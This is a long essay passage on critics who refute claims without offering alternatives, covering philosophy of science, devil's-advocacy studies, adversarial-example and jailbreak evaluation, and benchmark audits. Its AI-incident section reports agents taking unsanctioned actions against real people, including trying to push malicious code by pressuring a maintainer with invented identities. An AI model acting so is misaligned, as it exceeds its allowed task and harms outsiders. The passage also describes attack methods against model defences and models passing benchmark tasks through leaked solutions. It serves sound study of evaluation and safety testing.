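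Laudan's distinction also applies to the medical chatbot. The engineers can keep improving it after the tester has published her three conversations without being irrational or denying what she found. But if the firm sells it to parents as a chatbot that never gives children's doses, the firm is asking them to accept the claim she refuted.

### Evidence that only a rival brings to light

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos's, wanted rivals for a different reason. In his summary of a chapter of *Against Method*, reproduced in *Feyerabend 3* (2018) on the blog Running with Harlots, he claims that hypotheses which contradict well-confirmed theories yield evidence that scientists can't get in any other way. On this view, a critic's refutation can be sound without an alternative, but she may need an alternative to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*,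 he concluded from this in the late 1960s that scientists should construct and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to have the best chance of falsifying the ones they hold.

His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. According to the second law of thermodynamics as physicists first understood it, nothing can take heat from a body at a single temperature and turn all of it into motion. A jiggling particle seems to do this constantly, since only the heat of the liquid keeps it moving. But proving this directly would require measuring the heat that the liquid gives up to one particle, which is not feasible. The rival kinetic theory, according to which heat is the motion of molecules, gave physicists something easier to measure. Einstein showed in 1905 that the average of the squared distance a particle travels should grow in proportion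 to time, so a particle typically gets twice as far in four times as long. Jean Perrin confirmed this under a microscope, which refuted the strict form of the second law.

Feyerabend probably claims too much for the example. Physicists could watch the particles and describe their motion, in terms that conflict with the strict law, without first adopting the kinetic theory. But they had reason to doubt this description, because currents or vibrations might have been moving the particles. The success of the kinetic theory helped to remove that doubt. The rival theory was therefore useful, but it's much harder to show that the refuting fact would have stayed hidden without it.

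Popper made a more modest version of the point, which Lakatos reports and plays down. Suppose two theories both fit the known facts because they differ by less than anyone can measure. The difference gives experimenters a reason to build better instruments, and a better measurement may then refute one of the theories. For Popper, the rival theory prompts the measurement but isn't needed once the result is in, and it can even be false. For instance, anyone who took Newcomb and Hall's altered law seriously had a good reason to observe the moon more carefully.

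### Experiments with plans and counter-plans

Experiments in management research come closer than the history of physics to isolating what an alternative adds, because nobody can rerun that history without Einstein to see what Newton's critics would have achieved alone. The experiments compare two ways of challenging a business plan. In *devil's advocacy*, someone attacks the plan without proposing another. In *dialectical inquiry*, someone draws up a counter-plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

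The second method goes back to a field study that Richard Mason published in 1969. He worked with a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost contrary views of how to run it. Mason presented them with a plan and a counter-plan, and showed that every piece of the company's operating data could support either. The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures, but they actually disagreed about the underlying assumptions. They then drew up a new plan. However, the study had no second company that heard only objections, so it doesn't show how much the counter-plan contributed.

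In a laboratory study, *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, Schwenk and Cosier (1980) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the plain advice of an expert, and tested how well people made predictions afterwards. In the usual task of this type, a participant sees several figures, perhaps from a company's accounts, and predicts another. The experimenter has fixed the rule that connects them, so each prediction has a correct answer. In another experiment that year, Cosier varied the difficulty of the goal and the context of the decision, and found no significant difference overall between the two methods.

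Schweiger and Finger (1984) doubted that such studies had tested either method well, partly because their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material mattered. A prediction task also seems to put counter-plans at a disadvantage. If the expert is right about which figures matter, a counter-plan that reverses his assumptions is bound to be wrong, and hearing it leaves the participants worse off. A devil's advocate could point out real gaps in the expert's reasoning without recommending anything false.

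Later experimenters used groups and business cases, which are written descriptions of a company and its problems. In a typical devil's advocacy group, half the members write recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other half criticise these, and the first half revise them until everybody can accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the second half write their own recommendations from contrary assumptions. Consensus groups just talk until they agree. Judges who don't know which method a group used can then rate its recommendations.

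The results show fairly clearly that criticism helps even when the critic proposes nothing. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared the three methods in the laboratory and found that devil's advocacy groups produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier studies as finding that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers a partial explanation. Groups that used devil's advocacy or a counter-plan did significantly better than the average of their own members, but consensus groups didn't, which suggests that agreeable discussion wastes some of what people know.

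Devil's advocacy had a drawback in the 1986 experiment, where members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision. The devil's advocates also depended on someone else to write a better plan in response to their objections. The experiments therefore support criticism without a replacement when the builders are willing to produce one, but they provide little evidence about critics whom nobody answers.

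It is much less clear whether a counter-plan does more good than plain criticism. In the 1986 experiment, groups with a counter-plan produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy groups, but not better recommendations. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer over their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game, using final-year students and experienced managers. Groups with a counter-plan positioned themselves better for the long term and were more satisfied.

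Experiments of this size could easily contradict one another by chance. If researchers divide 25 groups about evenly between two methods, the true difference must be around 1.2 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. With a difference that large, the average group using the better method would outdo nearly nine in ten of the groups using the worse one. Such a study would often miss a moderate advantage for counter-plans or for plain criticism. If either had an advantage of 1.2 standard deviations on every kind of task, researchers would probably have found it by now.

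*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. The laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy, and the case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. Counter-plans may work better for real managers, who understand the business well enough to draw up a good one, but the field studies can't establish this, because researchers who help a company through a debate and then report that it went well have nothing to compare it with.

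### What the groups can't show

The participants in the experiments were mostly students. A follow-up, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), used fast-rising middle managers, but the two methods of debate again led to better decisions than consensus did.

Other limits apply to both managers and students. No company carries out the plans, so judges can assess only how good a recommendation looks on paper. A group that has just heard many objections may have learnt mainly how to write a plan that withstands them. Participants all work from the same few pages and can't ask a customer. None of them has spent years on the plan being criticised, which presumably makes criticism easier to take. Fjermestad notes that the experiments leave out leadership, though in a company the person in charge usually decides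 whether to listen. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the evidence on devil's advocacy mixed and dependent on context, with less of it from outside the laboratory.

The counter-plans in these experiments also aren't much like general relativity. People write them on request in an hour or so by reversing someone else's assumptions, and they needn't think the result is any good. Einstein spent eight years looking for his theory, and he didn't find it by reversing Newton's. The experiments can suggest what happens when a group requires its critics to propose something, but they provide little evidence about what a real rival adds after a search like Einstein's.

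### Critics who mean what they say

The devil's advocates in these studies were also playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wondered whether this weakens them. An extract from her work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she tested this. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. On the first ballot, each learnt that two others also favoured a low sum. Another person, B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. A program supplied all the arguments, which were identical in both cases.

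When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed further support for their initial view. It seems people can treat an assigned objection as an exercise and feel that they have passed it.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate more effective by varying what people knew about his real view. In one condition he was known to believe what he argued, in another he was known to believe the opposite, and in a third nobody knew his view. The researchers counted participants' solutions and rated their quality. A sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates. Surprisingly, he did better even than the one who agreed with his own arguments, which suggests that being asked to object is enough to weaken an objection. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and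 Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that a single person who challenges a majority frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

More and better ideas in a laboratory don't guarantee that a team will work well. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. But their meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. The conflict may have harmed those teams, or they may have quarrelled because they were already doing badly.

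If sincerity matters this much, the experiments on business plans may understate the value of a tester or reviewer who really believes something is wrong. It may also be a mistake to require such a critic to offer a counter-plan, because she might have to argue for one she doesn't believe in. Nemeth's experiments can't show whether it is, because B argued for a higher sum whenever he dissented, sincerely or not. To find out, someone would have to compare sincere objectors with and without proposals of their own.

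## What attacks and red-team tests show about an AI system

Attack researchers in AI raise objections without an experimenter asking them to. They have mostly studied image classifiers, which are programs that identify what a picture shows. Around 2013, researchers reported that they could make a classifier get a picture wrong by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A picture changed in this way is called an *adversarial example*. Builders have since proposed hundreds of defences, and typically claim that a defended classifier will stay accurate under attack.

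### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An image classifier's ordinary accuracy is an average, which anyone can estimate from a few hundred pictures. Robustness concerns the worst case. An attacker may alter each picture in any way up to a fixed amount, and the classifier gets credit for a picture only if it labels every permitted version correctly. There are far too many versions to check, so a tester runs an attack, which is a search for a version the classifier gets wrong, and gives credit if the search finds none.

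Suppose a tester tries one attack on 1,000 pictures and fools the classifier on 200 of them. Its worst-case accuracy on those 1,000 pictures is then at most 80%. A second attack fools it on 150 of the remaining 800, which lowers the limit to 65%. More attacks can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged. If a third attack fools it on no other pictures, the limit stays at 65%, but the true figure could still be 40% or zero.

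*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares two measures of a classifier's risk. L is its average loss when every picture gets the worst permitted alteration, and L̂ is its average loss against one particular attacker. No attacker can do more damage than the worst case, so L̂ is never greater than L. The difference, L − L̂, is the classifier's *obscurity* to that attacker. A low L̂ can mean that the classifier makes few mistakes, or that the attacker is bad at finding them. Nobody can calculate L exactly in practice, but builders can often judge whether a test would have found mistakes if there were any, which is much the same as what Mayo asks of a severe test.

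The gap can be large enough to change which defence a buyer should choose. On a standard set of small colour photographs, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its builders had used. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, kept 47%. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while adversarial training stayed near 47%. The critics showed which of the two defences to prefer without proposing a new one.

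A mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a system's robustness, which attacks can't. Some builders offer such proofs, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robustness they could prove at the time was still lower than what adversarial training seemed to achieve.

Looking for the worst case is useful even to someone who expects no attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A tester who tries it on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so she can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. If a skilled attacker tries to make the system fail and can't, the tester has much better reason to think it won't fail by chance.

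An attack can test a defence only if the builder has said what the attacker may do. Security researchers call this statement a *threat model*, and it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If no limits are stated, an attacker could replace the cat in the picture with a dog, and the builder could dismiss any successful attack as one he never meant to stop.

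Nicholas Carlini, the first of these authors, is a security researcher who has helped to break many defences. He made a complaint of this kind about InstaHide, a 2020 scheme for disguising private images so that someone else could train a model on them. Its builders, he objected, had made no claim definite enough to refute. His objection shows that nobody has said clearly in what sense the disguised images are safe, but it doesn't show that they are unsafe. By this standard, the chatbot firm deserves some credit for writing "never", which is definite enough to refute.

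The threat model restricts critics too. If a builder claims that a classifier withstands one kind of alteration and an attacker uses another, the attack may reveal something useful about the classifier, but Carlini and colleagues say that it doesn't break the defence.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static* test uses existing attacks that researchers tuned against earlier defences. A new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. An *adaptive attack* uses knowledge of how the new defence works. A defence has to survive static tests, but Carlini and colleagues think that surviving them is very weak evidence of robustness. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except perhaps a secret that the builder can easily replace. Security researchers have followed this principle since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883.

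People who build a defence are badly placed to run the adaptive test on it. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, points out that someone who has spent six months on a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because if she succeeded she would have nothing to publish. He doesn't think anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation, but strong attacks take time.

Most published defences are ones that their builders failed to break, and builders fail more often when they attack weakly. Reviewers can't catch every weakly tested defence. Each of the main conferences was then receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defences, and few reviewers knew how to check them. The usual advice is that builders should do their best to defeat a defence once they have finished it. This is good advice, although it requires people to argue against their own work.

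### What the re-evaluations taught

Outsiders have repeatedly done the job instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recent methods, from seven papers, meant to detect and reject altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. They ran each method against three attackers: one who didn't know it was there, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but couldn't see its exact settings. Even against the first attacker, six methods did significantly worse than their builders believed. Each of the other two attackers defeated all ten.

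A detector counted as defeated only if it did no better than guessing, even when its owner was willing to reject half of all genuine pictures by mistake. In practice, an attacker could succeed without weakening a detector nearly that much. But the ten detectors weren't equally useless. One forced the attacker to alter a colour photograph almost twice as much as he would have without it, which might matter to some users even if it doesn't stop the attack.

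The builders of the ten detectors had assumed that altered pictures differ detectably from natural ones. Several had found such a difference, but it turned out to be specific to the attacks they had used. Other researchers therefore learned something about adversarial examples as well as about the detectors.

The next re-evaluation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), looked for a common cause of failure. It examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven had the same flaw. They made the classifier's mistakes hard for the usual attacks to find but did not remove them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, each within the threat model its builders had stated.

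They also described signs that readers could use to recognise the flaw. For example, an attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always succeed, so if he sometimes fails, something is wrong with the test. Something is also wrong if an attacker who knows less about the defence does better than one who knows more. A builder can look for these signs without inventing a new attack, and in that sense the critics did provide a better test, even though they didn't offer a better defence.

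Adversarial training did not have the flaw. Athalye and two colleagues attacked it, got the same 47%, and reported that their experiments didn't invalidate its builders' claims. People had more reason to believe this from researchers who had just broken most of the competing defenses than from the builders themselves.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test of some kind, compared with almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they had initially selected.

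This time the critics needed no new tools. Many builders had tested their defences with an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without adapting it again. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote up their reasoning on each defence from the first reading of the paper onwards, including their early guesses, so that others could learn to do the same. They also found that many builders who combined a new defence with adversarial training produced a less robust system than adversarial training alone would have given them.

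Carlini thought there was otherwise no deep lesson in how the thirteen defences failed, since earlier ones had failed in much the same way. He was worried because the builders knew about the flaw found in 2018 and had argued at length that they had avoided it. By then, people in the field could have guessed most of what another broken defence would show about defences. They learned more about their testing methods, which looked better on paper but still didn't work.

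Nearly all of this comes from a small circle of people. Carlini is an author of all three studies, and he says he has co-written more attacks on such defences than the rest of the field combined. But Uesato's group at DeepMind reached similar conclusions separately in 2018. In 2020 Carlini and his co-authors released their code and wrote to the builders of all thirteen defences. One team never answered, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

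### Finding a fault in the test instead

Breaking a defence takes a lot of work, and Zimmermann and colleagues question whether a critic should have to do it. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Suppose someone claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A critic could refute the claim by finding a fast method for one of the hardest such problems. That would be among the greatest discoveries in computer science, but normally she would just point out a mistake in the proof.

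Their own method for finding the mistake is to plant a flaw. They keep most of the builder's classifier and replace its final stage, so that every test picture has at least one permitted alteration that changes the answer. Then they run the builder's original attack on the modified classifier. If the attack doesn't find the planted flaw, it was too weak to show that the real classifier is robust. They also try random alterations to check how hard the flaw is to find.

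The original attacks missed the planted flaws in eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks also found the planted flaws, so the test doesn't fail every attack.

A critic who uses this method establishes less than one who breaks the defence. The defence may be robust even if the evidence for it is bad, just as sound could be eternal even though being intangible doesn't prove it. But Zimmermann and colleagues say we should presume that a defence is not robust until somebody gives good evidence that it is. If the builder's evidence fails, that presumption applies again, and he can't insist that the critic produce an adversarial example before he withdraws his claim. This seems right for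 someone deciding whether to rely on the defence, but it doesn't justify claiming that the defence is broken.

### Why language models are harder to test

Defences for language models had similar problems. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first evaluations of some defences overstated how robust those defences were, and that attackers could still get harmful text from most models.

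Rando and colleagues think the problem itself has got worse. With an image classifier, everybody could agree that an attacker was allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and that the attack succeeded if the classifier labelled a cat as a dog. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, has no such definition. Attackers can write anything, at any length. What counts as harmful is a matter of judgement, and non-experts have difficulty telling whether dangerous instructions would work.

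Researchers often leave this judgement to another language model, which makes further mistakes. It may count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, including harmless nonsense. A defence that uses the same model to block bad replies will get a perfect score by definition.

The best attacks on language models also tend to come from people rather than automatic search, so the upper limit depends heavily on whom the builder could hire. Companies change their models without announcing it, often to stop a newly reported attack. This protects the public, but researchers may be unable to repeat a test from a month ago because the model they tested no longer exists.

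Rando and colleagues also set out replies to their argument. One is that researchers may only have moved from a toy problem to the real one, which was always hard. Another is that preventing a jailbreak may be simpler, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain replies. Nobody ever needs the medical chatbot to give children's doses, for example. But a parent could ask for the dose per kilogram in one message and the average weight of a three-year-old in the next, and the firm would have to decide whether the two answers together count as a dose.

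The third reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack but see hardly any progress on the worst case. They suggest that researchers say whether they are trying to warn the public about a real danger or find out whether defences are improving. Showing that a model produces harmful text can be a useful warning even if the researcher can't measure the harm exactly. Tracking progress in defences requires a small, precisely defined problem, even if it is artificial.

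### One failure and a rate of failure

Red-teamers mostly show that a system can fail, as the tester did when she refuted "never". To estimate how often it fails, someone needs a sample from a population they can specify.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did this by having AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps on their own, solve a security challenge in the networks. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines. They went through all 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to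 press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

A single such run refutes the belief that a model with safety training won't do this unless told to. AISI says it was not clear before that agents needed to be told not to do it.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 4% to 15%. AISI gives the number of runs for two of its seven models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that all the unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in one run, so the other nine of the ten runs must have been runs of Mythos 5.

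| | Runs | With unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The 8% is the overall share across these models and does not describe any one of them. It would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, even with no change in how any agent behaved.

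The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public offers to collaborate and left behind accounts that later agents found and reused. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. Runs that influence one another provide less information than the same number of independent runs, and the totals don't show how much less.

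The sample also reflects the particular conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain everything. But AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and readers can't work that out from the table either.

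### What a clean result would have meant

Even if all 122 runs had gone as intended, AISI could not have concluded that agents never attack strangers. If the true rate is p, the chance of 122 clean runs is (1 − p)¹²². This is 5% when p is 2.4%, so the 95% upper limit would have been 2.4%. Agents that attacked strangers in one run out of fifty would have had about an 8.5% chance of producing a clean record.

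This limit would also have applied only to the two simulated networks, the seven models and the instructions that AISI used. A red-teamer can't state even a limit like this, because her conversations aren't a random sample. If she finds nothing in a week, a reader needs to know what she tried and whether she has found faults of this kind before. Zimmermann's method would help here too. The firm could give her a version of the chatbot with a known fault and see whether she finds it. If she misses it, her failure to find faults in the real chatbot is little evidence that it has none.

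### Comparing success rates

A week after AISI's discovery, Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported it alongside Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about 2 in 100,000. AISI's rate was more than 8,000 in 100,000, nearly four thousand times as high.

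The Anthropic and AISI figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic's tests are four thousand times safer. Anthropic's models were supposed to be in sealed environments and reached the internet only because of a set-up error, whereas AISI allowed internet access on purpose. Presumably most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs gave the model no opportunity to reach outside systems. Anthropic also counted cases where a model got into an organisation's systems, while AISI counted attempts, including unsuccessful ones. To compare the two, someone would need to know how many of Anthropic's runs had internet access, and then count the same kind of event in both sets.

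Researchers make less obvious versions of this mistake when they compare *attack success rates*, the share of attempts in which an attack gets a model to misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* considers a new attack that succeeds 65% of the time and an old one that succeeds 40%. The same figures could be three-year survival rates from a medical trial of a new treatment and an old one. Doctors would reject that comparison if the researchers had followed one group for three years and the other for two.

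Attack success rates can mislead when researchers count attempts differently. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries, and its inventor tries it 20 times on each request and records a success if any try works. The reported success rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A rival attack that works 40% of the time, tried once per request, gets a lower score even though it is far stronger.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which the 64% and the 40% do not. Each rate must also measure its quantity validly, which it won't if the judge keeps mistaking harmless replies for harmful ones. A precise definition isn't enough to meet these conditions, because researchers could define misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly, and learn nothing about safety.

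### Is red teaming for show?

Some people suspect that companies hire red teams for appearances. A company can choose the testers, give them a few days with an early version, and announce that it has tested its product thoroughly. If it would have released the product whatever they found, their findings did not affect that decision. People can also suspect that a company may not mind reports that its model is alarmingly capable, since customers pay for capability.

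Both suspicions are good reasons to ask what the company would have done if the result had been different, and whether it wrote this down beforehand.

In the AISI incident, the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then published a list of its own mistakes. It had not reconsidered its policy of open internet access as models became more capable, and nobody was watching the agents while they worked. It says it will change both. But AISI wrote this account and praises its own safety practices in it. It intends to have METR, an outside research organisation, review the incident, and that review will be better evidence. Headlines tend to drop the qualifications. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* is accurate in that nobody told the agents to attack anyone, but a reader wouldn't guess that some had received faulty instructions.

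### The quarrel over Glaze

The fiercest complaints about attack researchers are about what happens to people who relied on a defence. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, leads the group that made Glaze, a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. Glaze adds slight noise to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a model trained on it will perform badly. Carlini and several colleagues found and published a way round this.

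In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini responds to messages that Zhao wrote about him on a public server with 15,000 members. According to Carlini, Zhao accused him of not caring about people or about improving security. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. But he also thinks that nobody can fix something without knowing it's broken, and he defends the way he published.

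Carlini's defence depends on how hard a flaw is to repair. Some flaws are *patchable*, so the builders can fix them and protect everyone. When Carlini found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw before making it public. Other flaws are *unpatchable*. If someone broke a widely used encryption method, its designers could release a better one, but anyone who had kept copies of old encrypted files could still read them. Carlini thinks critics should publish unpatchable flaws at once, because any delay lets more people rely on the broken system.

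He puts Glaze in the second group. Once an artist has published a picture, she can't update the copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who wants to train a model on the picture can save it and wait for an attack. A better version of Glaze will protect only later pictures. He sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but he saw no reason to wait for a fix.

Zhao's side also has good arguments. Carlini's argument is strongest for pictures that artists haven't published yet. For those already online, publishing the attack may cause harm that would otherwise have come years later or not at all. Most people who copy an artist's style are not security researchers, and a defense that an expert can break still stops nearly everyone else. Even if Glaze doesn't protect her work as claimed, an artist who gives it up may have no alternative except to stop showing her work, and she needs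 to show it to find customers.

Carlini would reply that somebody else would soon have found the attack, which he describes as quite simple. He has some evidence for this, because another group announced the same discovery a week after he published a way to copy part of a commercial language model. But one such case doesn't show how long Glaze would have lasted. The attack shows that copying despite Glaze is easier than artists had thought, but it doesn't refute Glaze's builders if they claimed only to make copying harder.

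Another of Carlini's cases suggests that whether to disclose a flaw depends on more than whether it can be patched. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment. It was patchable in principle, but the system's builders had left and nobody could repair it. He kept quiet for four years, partly because students had to use the system, so telling them would only have helped attackers. The most important consideration seems to be whether the people at risk can act on the news. If artists heard about the attack before the people who wanted to copy them did, they could at least stop uploading pictures they had believed were safe.

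## Audits of benchmarks and published results

People who choose between AI models mostly rely on scores. An auditor can show that a score is misleading without attacking the model or building a better one.

Suppose the chatbot firm advertises a score of 90% on a benchmark of 500 questions about children's illnesses, each with one right answer. An auditor might start with the answer key. If 50 of its answers are wrong, a chatbot that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and one that scores 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. She might then check the marking program. The score is too low if the program accepts "38 degrees" but not "38 °C", and too high if it accepts any reply with a 38 in it. The score may also be too high if the chatbot's training data included the questions, because the chatbot could be repeating memorized answers.

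Two other faults can mislead readers even when the 90% score is correct. If the firm claims a twenty-point lead over an older chatbot but ran the older one with the wrong settings, it has exaggerated the lead. If the questions mostly test whether a chatbot can follow a long paragraph, rather than what it knows about medicine, the benchmark has poor construct validity.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

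SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. For each problem, the model gets a real report of a fault or missing feature from one of twelve open-source projects, along with the code from before anyone dealt with the report. The model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests, short programs that check whether the software works. The model can't see some of these tests, which the project's programmers wrote to go with their own fix.

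OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's tests were unfair. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Companies widely used this benchmark to report progress. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

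OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the problem description doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name will fail. In another 26, the tests check for more than the description covers. One of these problems describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three faults that the programmers had fixed together. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

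OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it audited. That is 59.4% of those problems but 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, so a reader who applies the first figure to the whole benchmark will overestimate the share more than threefold. The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The tests for those problems can't reject every correct solution, because o3 usually passed them, but they might accept incomplete ones.

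If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved nearly every solvable problem. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled that a parameter had been introduced around version 4.1 of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description didn't mention it.

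OpenAI suspected that models had seen the solutions in training, so it had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed them, though OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems had leaked, so nobody can subtract the effect from the published scores. The effect could be large enough to matter, since 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as scores had improved in the previous six months.

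Tests that are too strict lower a model's score and leakage raises it, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes that problem, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix fails it, so the benchmark can rank the two in the wrong order. That was reason enough for OpenAI to stop reporting scores on it, whether or not a better benchmark existed.

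### A replacement that lasted four and a half months

OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined the flagged tasks in more depth and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

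The table compares the best scores OpenAI reports with the highest scores that would be possible if no model could pass a broken task.

| Benchmark and review | Broken tasks | Highest possible score | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% |

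The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than the supposed maximum, so models must be passing broken tasks. That score means 587 passes, but the engineers left only 482 tasks that they didn't count as broken, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

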